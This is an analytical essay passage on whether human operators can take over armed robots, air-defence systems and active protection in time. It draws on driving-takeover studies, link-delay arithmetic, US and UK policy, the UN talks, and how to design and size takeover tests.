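In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how drivers steered after taking over from automation on a simulated motorway. The automation switched itself off either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both conditions, the 37 drivers in the analysis took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane. After the first ten seconds or so, they steered more steadily if the handover had come at a fixed time. Part of this difference may be because the other handovers always came when drivers had just been looking away from the road.

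In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) found a shorter period. In their combined data from two simulator experiments on city roads, weaving and speed settled within eight to ten seconds, while heart rate and sweating took longer. They also cite three studies in which drivers said aloud when they felt in full control, on average after 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. For more than five minutes after taking over, about a quarter of drivers in another study spent over ten seconds of every minute outside their lane.

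These results differ partly because the roads and the definitions of "stable" differ, but they still support a practical distinction between stopping and steering. A driver can brake usefully with her first movement, but a swerve takes several good movements in a row, during the period when people steer worst. A short time budget makes this worse because, as Zhang and colleagues note, hurried drivers often brake or steer too hard. Gruden and colleagues mention drivers who pressed the brake and did nothing else to avoid the collision, which could be enough in a robot that stops when its operator brakes.

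### What applies to trained operators

Soldiers might respond faster than ordinary drivers. Liang and colleagues cite reports from four vehicle manufacturers on 1,143 real takeovers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. These were test drives, so the drivers were presumably trained and watching the road. A soldier whose only job is to watch one robot is in a similar position.

Training in the manual task does not remove the settling period. The drivers in the motorway experiment each had over ten years' experience, drove about 27,000 miles a year, and had used the simulator in two earlier studies, but they still needed more than half a minute to steady the car. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, notes that airline pilots also sometimes fail to recover an aircraft after its automation disengages, despite regular simulator practice.

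Understanding how the robot behaves may matter more than manual speed. In *Supporting Complex Robot Behaviors with Simple Interaction Tools*, Bruemmer, Gertman and colleagues recall an experiment in which operators who understood and trusted the robot's behaviour did better than they had when steering it entirely by hand, while those confused by what it did on its own initiative did worse, as they tried to counter it. An operator who has to work out why the robot is turning left takes seconds longer to decide whether to stop it.

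Most effects in the car experiments probably go in the same direction for military robots, but the numbers may differ. A weapon operator may need far longer than a driver to understand the situation, because an obstacle on a road is usually easier to recognise than an enemy.

### Delay on the link

A driver's command reaches her car almost at once, but a remote operator's command is delayed when it goes through a satellite. A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 km above the equator, so a signal sent up to it and back down travels at least 71,600 km, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The robot's picture and the operator's command in response both make this trip, so the full exchange takes at least about 0.48 seconds.

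Compressing the video, encrypting it and passing it through relay stations takes more time. Commonly quoted delays for Predator and Reaper drones are one to two seconds. Landing by hand with such a delay is difficult, and the US Air Force has traditionally had a crew near the runway handle takeoff and landing over a direct radio link.

Over a direct link, distance adds almost no delay, since a radio signal covers 200 km in less than a thousandth of a second, but the equipment can still be slow. Crandall and Goodrich reported a round trip of about half a second between their laptop and their wheeled robots, although both were on the same wireless network.

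Delay affects a takeover more than a stop command. Stopping takes one round trip, in which the picture arrives and the command goes back. Steering takes a round trip for each correction if the operator waits to see the effect of the last one. With a round-trip delay of 1.5 seconds, three corrections take at least 4.5 seconds. If she doesn't wait, she may correct the same error twice and send the vehicle too far the other way.

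### A robot approaching a person

Suppose the hypothetical armed vehicle is driving at speed *v* when a man steps out at a distance *d* ahead, and that it can brake at *a* = 3 m/s². Its brakes have to bite while there is still room to stop, so the time budget is

*B* = *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*).

| Speed | Man 5 m ahead | Man 10 m ahead | Man 20 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 3.4 s | 7.0 s | 14.2 s |
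| 10 km/h | 1.3 s | 3.1 s | 6.7 s |
| 20 km/h | None | 0.9 s | 2.7 s |

If the vehicle is travelling at 10 km/h and the man is 10 metres away, a soldier who is already watching can stop it in time, because she needs 1.7 seconds and has 3.1. If she has to take over from another activity, she needs 3.4 seconds, which is too long. This is the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds plus 0.7 seconds for the link and the brakes. If the man is 20 metres away, she has 6.7 seconds. She could probably brake by hand in that time, but she should not try to steer around him, because drivers typically need longer to settle.

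With a veto, the vehicle announces that it will pass the man on the left unless she objects. She needs the same 1.7 seconds to refuse, which leaves 1.4 seconds to judge whether the plan is safe. That is enough time to reject an obviously bad plan but hardly enough to assess a doubtful one.

When the vehicle is moving at 10 km/h and the man is only 5 metres away, no remote command arrives in time. The vehicle has to brake by itself, and people can control the outcome only through limits they set beforehand, mainly on its speed.

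### A missile 25 kilometres away

If a ship detects a missile 25 km away, the missile arrives in 83 seconds at 300 metres per second and in 28 seconds at 900. The crew has less time than that to decide, because its interceptor takes time to launch and reach the missile. Suppose the launch takes 3 seconds to prepare, and the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and has to meet the missile at least 3 km from the ship. The interceptor then needs 3 seconds of flight, so the crew has to order the launch within 67 seconds of detecting the slower missile, or within 18 seconds of detecting the faster one.

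The crew is on board, so the link delay is negligible. If the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a track and the crew needs 15 seconds to identify it and decide, the total is 20 seconds. The crew can then approve each shot against the slower missile and have 47 seconds left to call another ship, but they would be nearly two seconds too late against the faster one.

With a veto, the ship fires at the faster missile unless somebody objects within the 13 seconds left after the radar establishes the track. The crew can use those seconds if it already has a reason for doubt, such as a friendly missile test expected in that direction. If it has to look for a reason, it will probably run out of time. An order to hold fire takes a second or two, so someone who has recognised a mistake can still stop the launch in the last few seconds.

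A crew can have enough time and still make a bad decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, nearly as long as the crew facing the slower missile here.

A rule set in advance would also work better against faster missiles. Friendly fighters can fly at 300 metres per second, so a rule that treats everything at that speed as a missile is dangerous. Hardly any aircraft flies at 900 metres per second, so the ship can rely more on a fixed rule when people have the least time. The rule still depends on accurate radar data, as the false missile track of 2003 shows.

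### A grenade from 100 metres

The crew of an armoured vehicle has at most 0.4 seconds to respond to a rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres at 250 metres per second, so it can control active protection only by switching it on or off beforehand. The shortest average response time in the driving studies was longer, at 0.69 seconds, and those drivers only had to respond to a signal. A radio link or an identity check would add further delay, but the crew could not intervene in time even without it.

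The table compares the cases. For the missile, "full takeover" means that a person chooses the target and orders the shot.

| Event | Time budget | Full takeover | Veto | Stop or hold-fire command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 10 m ahead, vehicle at 10 km/h | 3.1 s | Usually too slow | If the plan is obviously bad | If the operator is watching |
| Missile at 300 m/s | 67 s | Possible | Possible | Possible |
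| Missile at 900 m/s | 18 s | Probably too slow | If the crew already has doubts | If the crew has recognised a mistake |
| Grenade at 250 m/s | 0.4 s at most | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

### One operator and several robots

When one operator supervises several robots, a robot may have to wait before she looks at it. Crandall and Goodrich compare this neglect to a delay on the communication link, because an operator who turns from robot A to robot B adds a delay to her control of A.

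A common estimate of how many robots one person can handle is the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. If neglect time is 60 seconds and interaction time is 20 seconds, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can handle, is four. While one robot works alone for a minute, she can help three others for 20 seconds each.

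This works only if the robots need the operator one at a time. If two need her at the same moment, one waits 20 seconds. That is about four times the round-trip delay to a robot on the Moon, which would be about 5 seconds by Crandall and Goodrich's figures.

Such collisions are common. Assume that neglect and interaction times vary at random around 60 and 20 seconds, following the exponential distribution that queueing theory often uses, and that the operator helps one robot at a time. Then:

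| Robots | Calls that find her busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 5 s |
| 3 | 47% | 12 s |
| 4 | 65% | 21 s |

With the four robots the formula allows, most calls have to wait, and the average wait is longer than a whole interaction. The formula also leaves out the time she needs to remember what the next robot was doing. If that adds 10 seconds to each visit, the fan-out falls to three.

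Fan-out is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much routine work one operator can do, but a poor guide to how many robots she can supervise safely. The time a robot waits for her attention should be added to the other delays in the inequality. One operator may be able to handle four robots that can stop and wait, but even two are too many if each might need her within three seconds.

### Ways to gain time

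Designers can give the operator more time to take over or reduce the time a takeover needs. An earlier warning gives the operator more time, and Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that detect hazards further ahead. If a vehicle travelling at 10 km/h detects a person at 20 metres instead of 10, the operator gains 3.6 seconds. However, a longer-range sensor does not help if the person steps out of a doorway 5 metres away.

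Warnings can also come too early. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as drivers get more time than they need, but get worse again if the warning is unnecessarily early, partly because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will take and add a buffer. This is sensible when the driver is visibly busy, but the prediction may fail for the unusually slow responses that cause accidents. The experiments in their 2025 preprint led researchers to recommend anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds, which suggests that no single figure will suit every takeover.

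Telling operators how reliable the automation currently is may help them take over faster, even if the alarm comes no earlier. Eriksson's thesis cites an experiment by Beller and colleagues in which drivers who had this information responded to a failure 1.1 seconds faster on average.

Driving more slowly both delays the collision and shortens the braking distance. With the man 10 metres away, halving the speed from 20 to 10 km/h more than triples the time available for a takeover, from 0.9 to 3.1 seconds. But the vehicle then takes 36 seconds instead of 18 to cross 100 metres of open ground, which may matter a great deal if it is under fire.

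A safe holding state can remove the deadline for a takeover. Once the vehicle has stopped for the man, the soldier can take a minute to understand the scene before she drives on. Gruden and colleagues cite researchers who concluded that some takeovers are almost impossible to complete well, and that in those cases the car should stop without asking the driver to try. This seems right for a ground robot in a quiet street. A ship under attack has no safe holding state, because the missile keeps coming while the crew holds fire.

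Designers can also set the intervention points in advance. A robot might stop before every junction, or a drone might need a fresh approval one minute before it reaches its target. The operator then knows when to look, and the evidence on predictable handovers suggests she would do better. Merat and colleagues doubt that regular interruptions are a practical way to keep car drivers attentive, and soldiers might start approving routine stops without looking. A few points where a decision could change are probably better than many at regular intervals.

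### When waiting loses the engagement

A commander can object that this extra time helps the enemy, because the faster missile comes 900 metres closer with every second of deliberation. Waiting can also leave the ship no time for a second shot. Suppose the ship needs 3 seconds to see whether the first interceptor has missed. Under the earlier assumptions, it must order the first launch within 56 seconds against the slower missile, and within 1.3 seconds against the faster one, to have time for another. Waiting for human approval would rule out a second shot at the faster missile, and so would a radar that needs 5 seconds to establish a track.

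The objection is sound as far as it goes, but it counts only one kind of loss. The earlier condition for a useful veto can weigh both kinds if the cost of waiting replaces wrong overrides. With *p* as the share of apparent missiles that are really friendly aircraft or false tracks, *h* as the share of these that the crew would recognise if it waited, and *q* as the reduction in the chance of stopping a real missile, waiting prevents more errors than it causes if

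*ph* > (1 − *p*)*q*.

Two of Patriot's eleven engagements in Iraq in 2003 were mistakes, so *p* was 2/11. If waiting exposed half of such mistakes, it would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the chance of stopping a real missile by less than 11 percentage points. If only one apparent missile in a hundred were false, the limit would be half a percentage point. Eleven engagements are too few to establish a general rate. The calculation also gives both errors equal weight, although a missile that hits a crowded ship may kill far more people than a mistaken shot at a fighter.

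A crew can keep some control without delaying a shot. If the ship fires as soon as it is ready unless someone has already ordered it to hold, the crew has less time to find a mistake but can still order it to hold if it notices one in time. The ship could instead delay each shot to give the crew longer to object, which makes more sense against the slower missile than against the faster one.

The objection is much weaker when the weapon is attacking and doesn't have to strike immediately. If a drone has found a parked truck and still has a link to its operator, ten more seconds of looking will rarely let the truck escape, but may be enough for the operator to notice who is standing beside it.

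## Rules and tests for the ability to regain control

An army is not necessarily obliged to take ten more seconds to look at a parked truck, even if it has the time. US policy requires designers to let people exercise judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't limit how long an intervention may take. Only a test can show whether an operator would intervene in time, and a convincing test needs far more trials than most experiments have had.

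### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They cover weapons that select targets by themselves, weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, and armed vehicles that people drive remotely. Unarmed vehicles are exempt, so the directive applies to a small tracked robot only if it is armed.

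The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they have to perform and which the machine will perform. It must also give them transparent feedback on the machine's status and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The hypothetical armed vehicle would arguably break this rule if its screen showed only "Route" while it waited for a blocked path to clear.

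A weapon also has to complete each engagement within a time and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. A drone that breaks off its attack if it hasn't reached its target within two minutes could meet this requirement without anyone monitoring it.

These rules do not give the operator a right to take over by hand. The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to switch the weapon on. The directive permits weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention, provided they pass its reviews and tests. It also adopts the principle that military AI should be "governable", which includes the ability to disengage or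 deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is closer to a general power to stop a machine, but a soldier who can switch off a vehicle may not be able to steer it.

The directive comes closest to setting a deadline in its definition of an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, which is one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Testers could turn this into a time limit by working out when the damage would become unacceptable and checking whether the operator's delays fit within that time. The directive doesn't ban weapons that fall short of this definition, but it treats them as unsupervised, and they may then need approval from more senior officials.

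The table applies the directive's categories to four designs.

| Design | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A gun that fires only at a target the soldier has approved | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone that flies on to a target its operator has locked, even if the link fails | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A gun that shoots down rockets to protect a crewed vehicle, under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
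| A gun that fires at anyone who enters a marked area | Autonomous | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

A drone locked onto a truck gets less scrutiny than one might expect, given that its operator can't control it late in the attack. The directive classes it as semi-autonomous, along with other "fire and forget" weapons, because a person chose the target. This reasoning is sound if the drone reliably follows the right truck, but much weaker if its software might switch to a bus.

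A single mode can change the category of a whole weapon. If the armed vehicle had a mode in which it fired at anyone in a marked area, it would need senior review even if soldiers rarely used that mode. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The rules on testing cover modes in more detail than the rules on interfaces do. When engineers change a weapon's software after its first operational tests, testers must identify any new operating states. A change to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the weapon can move from one state to another, may require a new operational test of the whole system. Removing the ten-second timer that puts the blocked vehicle into Hold would be such a change, though it might take only one line of code.

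### Pressure to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. There seems to be no public report of a new version, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, so the 2023 text is still the best available guide.

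The memorandum could make the rules looser or stricter. It aims to speed up the adoption of AI but also calls for systems that are "steerable and controllable" (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed update might shorten testing or reduce the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Around the same time, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with people (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*), although a person can have that authority without being able to exercise it in time.

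Military doctrine seems to be moving towards human supervision of AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance from April 2026 that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive does not require this, so the Pentagon could stop doing it without breaking its own rule.

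A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, also gives some evidence of how closely projects follow the department's broader guidelines on AI. It covered ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, an army may not learn until an accident that its operators are failing to take over.

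### British policy and the UN talks

British policy also gives operators no general right to take over. JSP 936 (2024), the Ministry of Defence's main rulebook on AI, applies throughout defence, including to unarmed systems that the American directive leaves out. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the ministry's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. "Context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for interpretation as "appropriate" does in the American text, so an operator could have a veto over one British weapon but no way to stop another.

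No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the existing laws of war apply to them. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

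The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The 128 parties to the existing treaty decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure.

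Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate such an agreement. It pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single state has a veto.

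The committee wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Since 2021, it has proposed that the restrictions include effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. The word "timely" would add a requirement to the American wording that testers could check against a time budget. A treaty that required only "human control" might make very little difference to an operator facing an incoming missile.

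### Rating an armed robot

Officials choosing between two robots need more detailed questions than these policies provide. Christen and colleagues designed their 2017 schema to help officials find ethical problems before they buy. Evaluators first check that the machine can sense, compute, communicate and act on its surroundings. They then consider how long it can run on its own supplies, how independent it is of human control, how it interacts with its surroundings, whether it learns and how far it can move.

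Trusilo and Burri's *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* (2021) requires a full evaluation if a robot scores high on any one of these five dimensions. Evaluators then apply 29 criteria, plus eight more if the robot's designers intended it to cause harm.

Evaluators give each criterion a colour and a low, medium or high weight. Green means the robot meets the criterion reliably enough, judged by the best available method. Amber means there is considerable doubt, or too much uncertainty for a credible rating. Red means the robot fails the criterion or meets it too unreliably, and grey means the criterion does not apply. There is no pass mark, but the more amber and red ratings a robot receives, the stronger the justification its buyers need. A weapon still needs a separate legal review, which must reach a clear conclusion.

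The criterion on overriding the system's wrong decisions is the one that anti-lock brakes met only in part: a machine that can take control without the operator's consent should tell her and let her regain it. For the armed vehicle, the ratings might be:

| Situation | What happens | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Remote: the soldier drives with the stick | The vehicle makes no decision for her to override | Grey |
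| Route: the path stays blocked for ten seconds | The vehicle switches to Hold and reports it, and she can select another mode at once | Green |
| Watch: the tracking software moves from an approved target to someone beside it | She can reject the target, but the mode hasn't changed and the screen gives no warning | Amber |
| Any mode: the radio link fails | The vehicle switches to Hold, and she cannot regain control until the link returns | Red |

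The vehicle gets a red rating for stopping and locking its gun, which is the safest behaviour in the table, and an amber rating for the most dangerous, in which the gun could fire at someone the soldier never chose. Red still seems right for the vehicle as a whole, because an enemy can jam the link at any time. The army could cite the locked gun to justify buying the vehicle, but it would also need to fix the tracking problem, which a single red rating would not show.

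In July 2020, Trusilo and Burri applied the schema to four existing robots. Their main example is ANYmal, a four-legged robot that was later part of the winning team in a DARPA contest for exploring underground spaces. They treat the ratings as a way to start discussion among engineers, lawyers and operators about how to make a design less risky, rather than as a verdict. They conclude that such discussions may be among the most important steps in developing these machines. ANYmal is not a weapon, so the example doesn't show how well the schema works for one.

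Some criteria are easier to evaluate this way than others. Evaluators can largely judge physical safeguards by inspecting the robot to see whether people can touch dangerous moving parts and whether they get enough warning. Christen and colleagues expected criteria about the operator to be fairly easy to evaluate too, because these criteria refer to standard conditions that products on the market have to meet. The takeover experiments suggest that they are harder to evaluate, because people's response times vary so much.

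A yes-or-no answer about whether a soldier can regain control doesn't capture this variation. Suppose two vehicles announce that they have taken control, and both return it when the soldier moves the stick. If one makes the announcement ten seconds before it would hit a man and the other makes it one second before, both pass, but only the first gives her a realistic chance of saving him. The answer also omits how many other vehicles she is supervising and whether she understands what this one is doing. The Patriot crews' veto might have passed too. An evaluator could consider all this when deciding whether the control is reliable enough for green, but would need measurements to do so.

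### A test of taking over

When an army tests whether soldiers can take over an armed robotic vehicle that makes a mistake, the test operators should have the same training as the soldiers who will use it, and be as tired and busy as those soldiers would be. Engineers who built the vehicle would probably do much better, because they know how it fails.

Each soldier supervises the vehicle in a simulator for two hours. Nothing goes wrong in most sessions, but in the rest a failure occurs at a random moment without warning: the vehicle drifts off its route, follows the wrong target, or changes mode by itself. Sometimes the link fails just as the soldier grabs the stick. The simulator reproduces delays and interruptions that engineers recorded during field exercises, because a constant average delay would be easier to handle than a link that freezes for two seconds and then recovers.

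Some sessions should include events that look like failures but aren't, such as a sharp turn to avoid a ditch that the soldier can't see. Without them, a soldier who took control at every surprise would get a perfect score. Testers should also run each failure with nobody intervening. If the vehicle usually stops by itself, a good result doesn't show that the soldier contributed anything.

| Measure | How to record it | What would be misleading |
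|---|---|---|
| Mode recognition | Pause at random moments and ask which mode the vehicle is in and what it will do next | Asking afterwards whether the display was clear |
| Time to effective control | Time from the first usable sign until the vehicle has stopped, or has stayed on a safe path for five seconds | Time until she first moves the stick |
| Workload | A standard questionnaire, and how well she answers radio calls during the session | How calm she looks |
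| Outcome | Whether the vehicle hits the man or fires at the wrong target | Whether she presses the correct button |

Pauses to ask the operator about the mode should come in separate sessions from the failures, because the question would prompt her to check it. A stopping test could have a man step out 10 metres ahead of the simulated vehicle as it drives at 10 km/h. The operator passes if the vehicle stops before it reaches him. A simulator allows the test to be repeated safely but cannot reproduce the fear of being shot at, so the army should repeat some trials in the field with dummies and blank ammunition.

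### How many trials are enough

If the soldiers succeed in all 30 trials, the army still knows very little about rare failures. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate is 1 percent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. After 300 successes in a row, testers can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1 percent. When there are no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The last column assumes two hours per trial and excludes the uneventful sessions.

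| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Hours in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 60,000 |

Testing for a limit of one failed takeover in 10,000 would take one simulator more than 20 years at eight hours a day. Even a limit of 1 percent might be far too high for a weapon, since it would allow ten failures a year if soldiers had to take over 1,000 times.

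The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve with people. Ten trials with each of 30 soldiers provide less evidence than one trial with each of 300, because a soldier who misunderstands a mode may make the same mistake every time. Practice also makes people faster, as the takeover experiments showed. To measure how soldiers cope with a real surprise, the army may need to test 300 different soldiers and expose each to only one failure.

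Splitting the trials between conditions weakens the result further. If the 300 trials are divided equally among six combinations of weather, terrain and jamming, each combination gets 50, and 50 trials without a failure only put an upper limit of 5.8 percent on its failure rate. The average failure rate across all six could hide a serious problem with jamming at night.

A strict test can also reject a good system. If the true failure rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted limit, the system has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Testers could allow one failure, but they would then need 473 trials to support the same 1 percent limit. They have to set the number of trials and allowed failures beforehand, because adding trials after each failure until the result is acceptable would make the stated confidence invalid.

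The army can learn more from each trial by recording how much time was left when the soldier gained control. Thirty successes with five seconds to spare are more reassuring than thirty with a tenth of a second. But estimating the rate of rare failures from these margins requires an assumption about the slowest responses, which a small test is unlikely to include.

Adding a second safeguard can also reduce the testing burden. If the soldier and an automatic brake each fail in 1 percent of cases, and their failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. The army could then run a few hundred trials of each safeguard to support the claim that it fails no more than 1 percent of the time. But smoke might blind the soldier's camera and the brake's sensor at the same time, so testers would also need trials in which difficult conditions affect both safeguards at once.

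### The dispute over meaningful human control

The difficulty of proving that people can intervene is part of a wider dispute over what "meaningful human control" should require. Campaigners have used the phrase for more than a decade to describe the control that people must keep over autonomous weapons. Anews reports that the coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons that target people.

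Some supporters of a strict rule want a person to be able to intervene during each attack. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that an operator should understand the situation around the target at the time of the attack, be able to notice changes, and be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly. This would matter if, for example, a truck driver surrendered after a drone had locked onto his truck, because no test beforehand could have shown that he would.

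The best objection to requiring that operators be able to regain control is that some attacks leave no time for it. The crew of an armoured vehicle cannot react before a grenade arrives, so a strict rule would forbid the automatic defence that might save them. The rule could exempt weapons that fire only at projectiles, but its supporters would then be accepting that the requirement depends on the target.

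Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, puts more weight on certification before use. She argues that people are often too slow and too fallible to control weapons usefully in real time, and that tests should have to show that a weapon performs better than people would. An advantage of this standard is that a weapon can fail it. If human crews wrongly attacked 2 percent of the objects they examined, 150 trials without a mistake would be fairly good evidence that a machine did better under the same conditions.

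But conditions in a war will change, because the enemy will look for situations the testers left out. Software updates also reduce the value of earlier trials. Certification can justify trusting a weapon in situations like those tested, but it cannot establish that the current situation is one of them, so someone still has to decide whether to switch the weapon on.

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, would vary the requirement according to the weapon, its task and its surroundings. They start from a high level of human control and allow exceptions that countries have agreed on, such as for defensive weapons that fire only at objects. This seems the most reasonable of the three positions, because the time available and the harm a mistake could do vary so much from case to case. A gun that intercepts grenades could work with human control exercised in advance,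 while a drone watching a parked truck would need a person's approval and a working way to abort.

The hardest problem for this approach is deciding which rule applies. Governments benefit from classing their own weapons as defensive, and the talks in Geneva show how hard it would be to agree on a list of exceptions. The setting can also change during a mission. A ship alone at sea in the morning may be near a busy airport by the afternoon, where its automatic mode is no longer acceptable. The crew might forget to change the mode by hand, and if the ship changed it automatically, they would have to notice the change.
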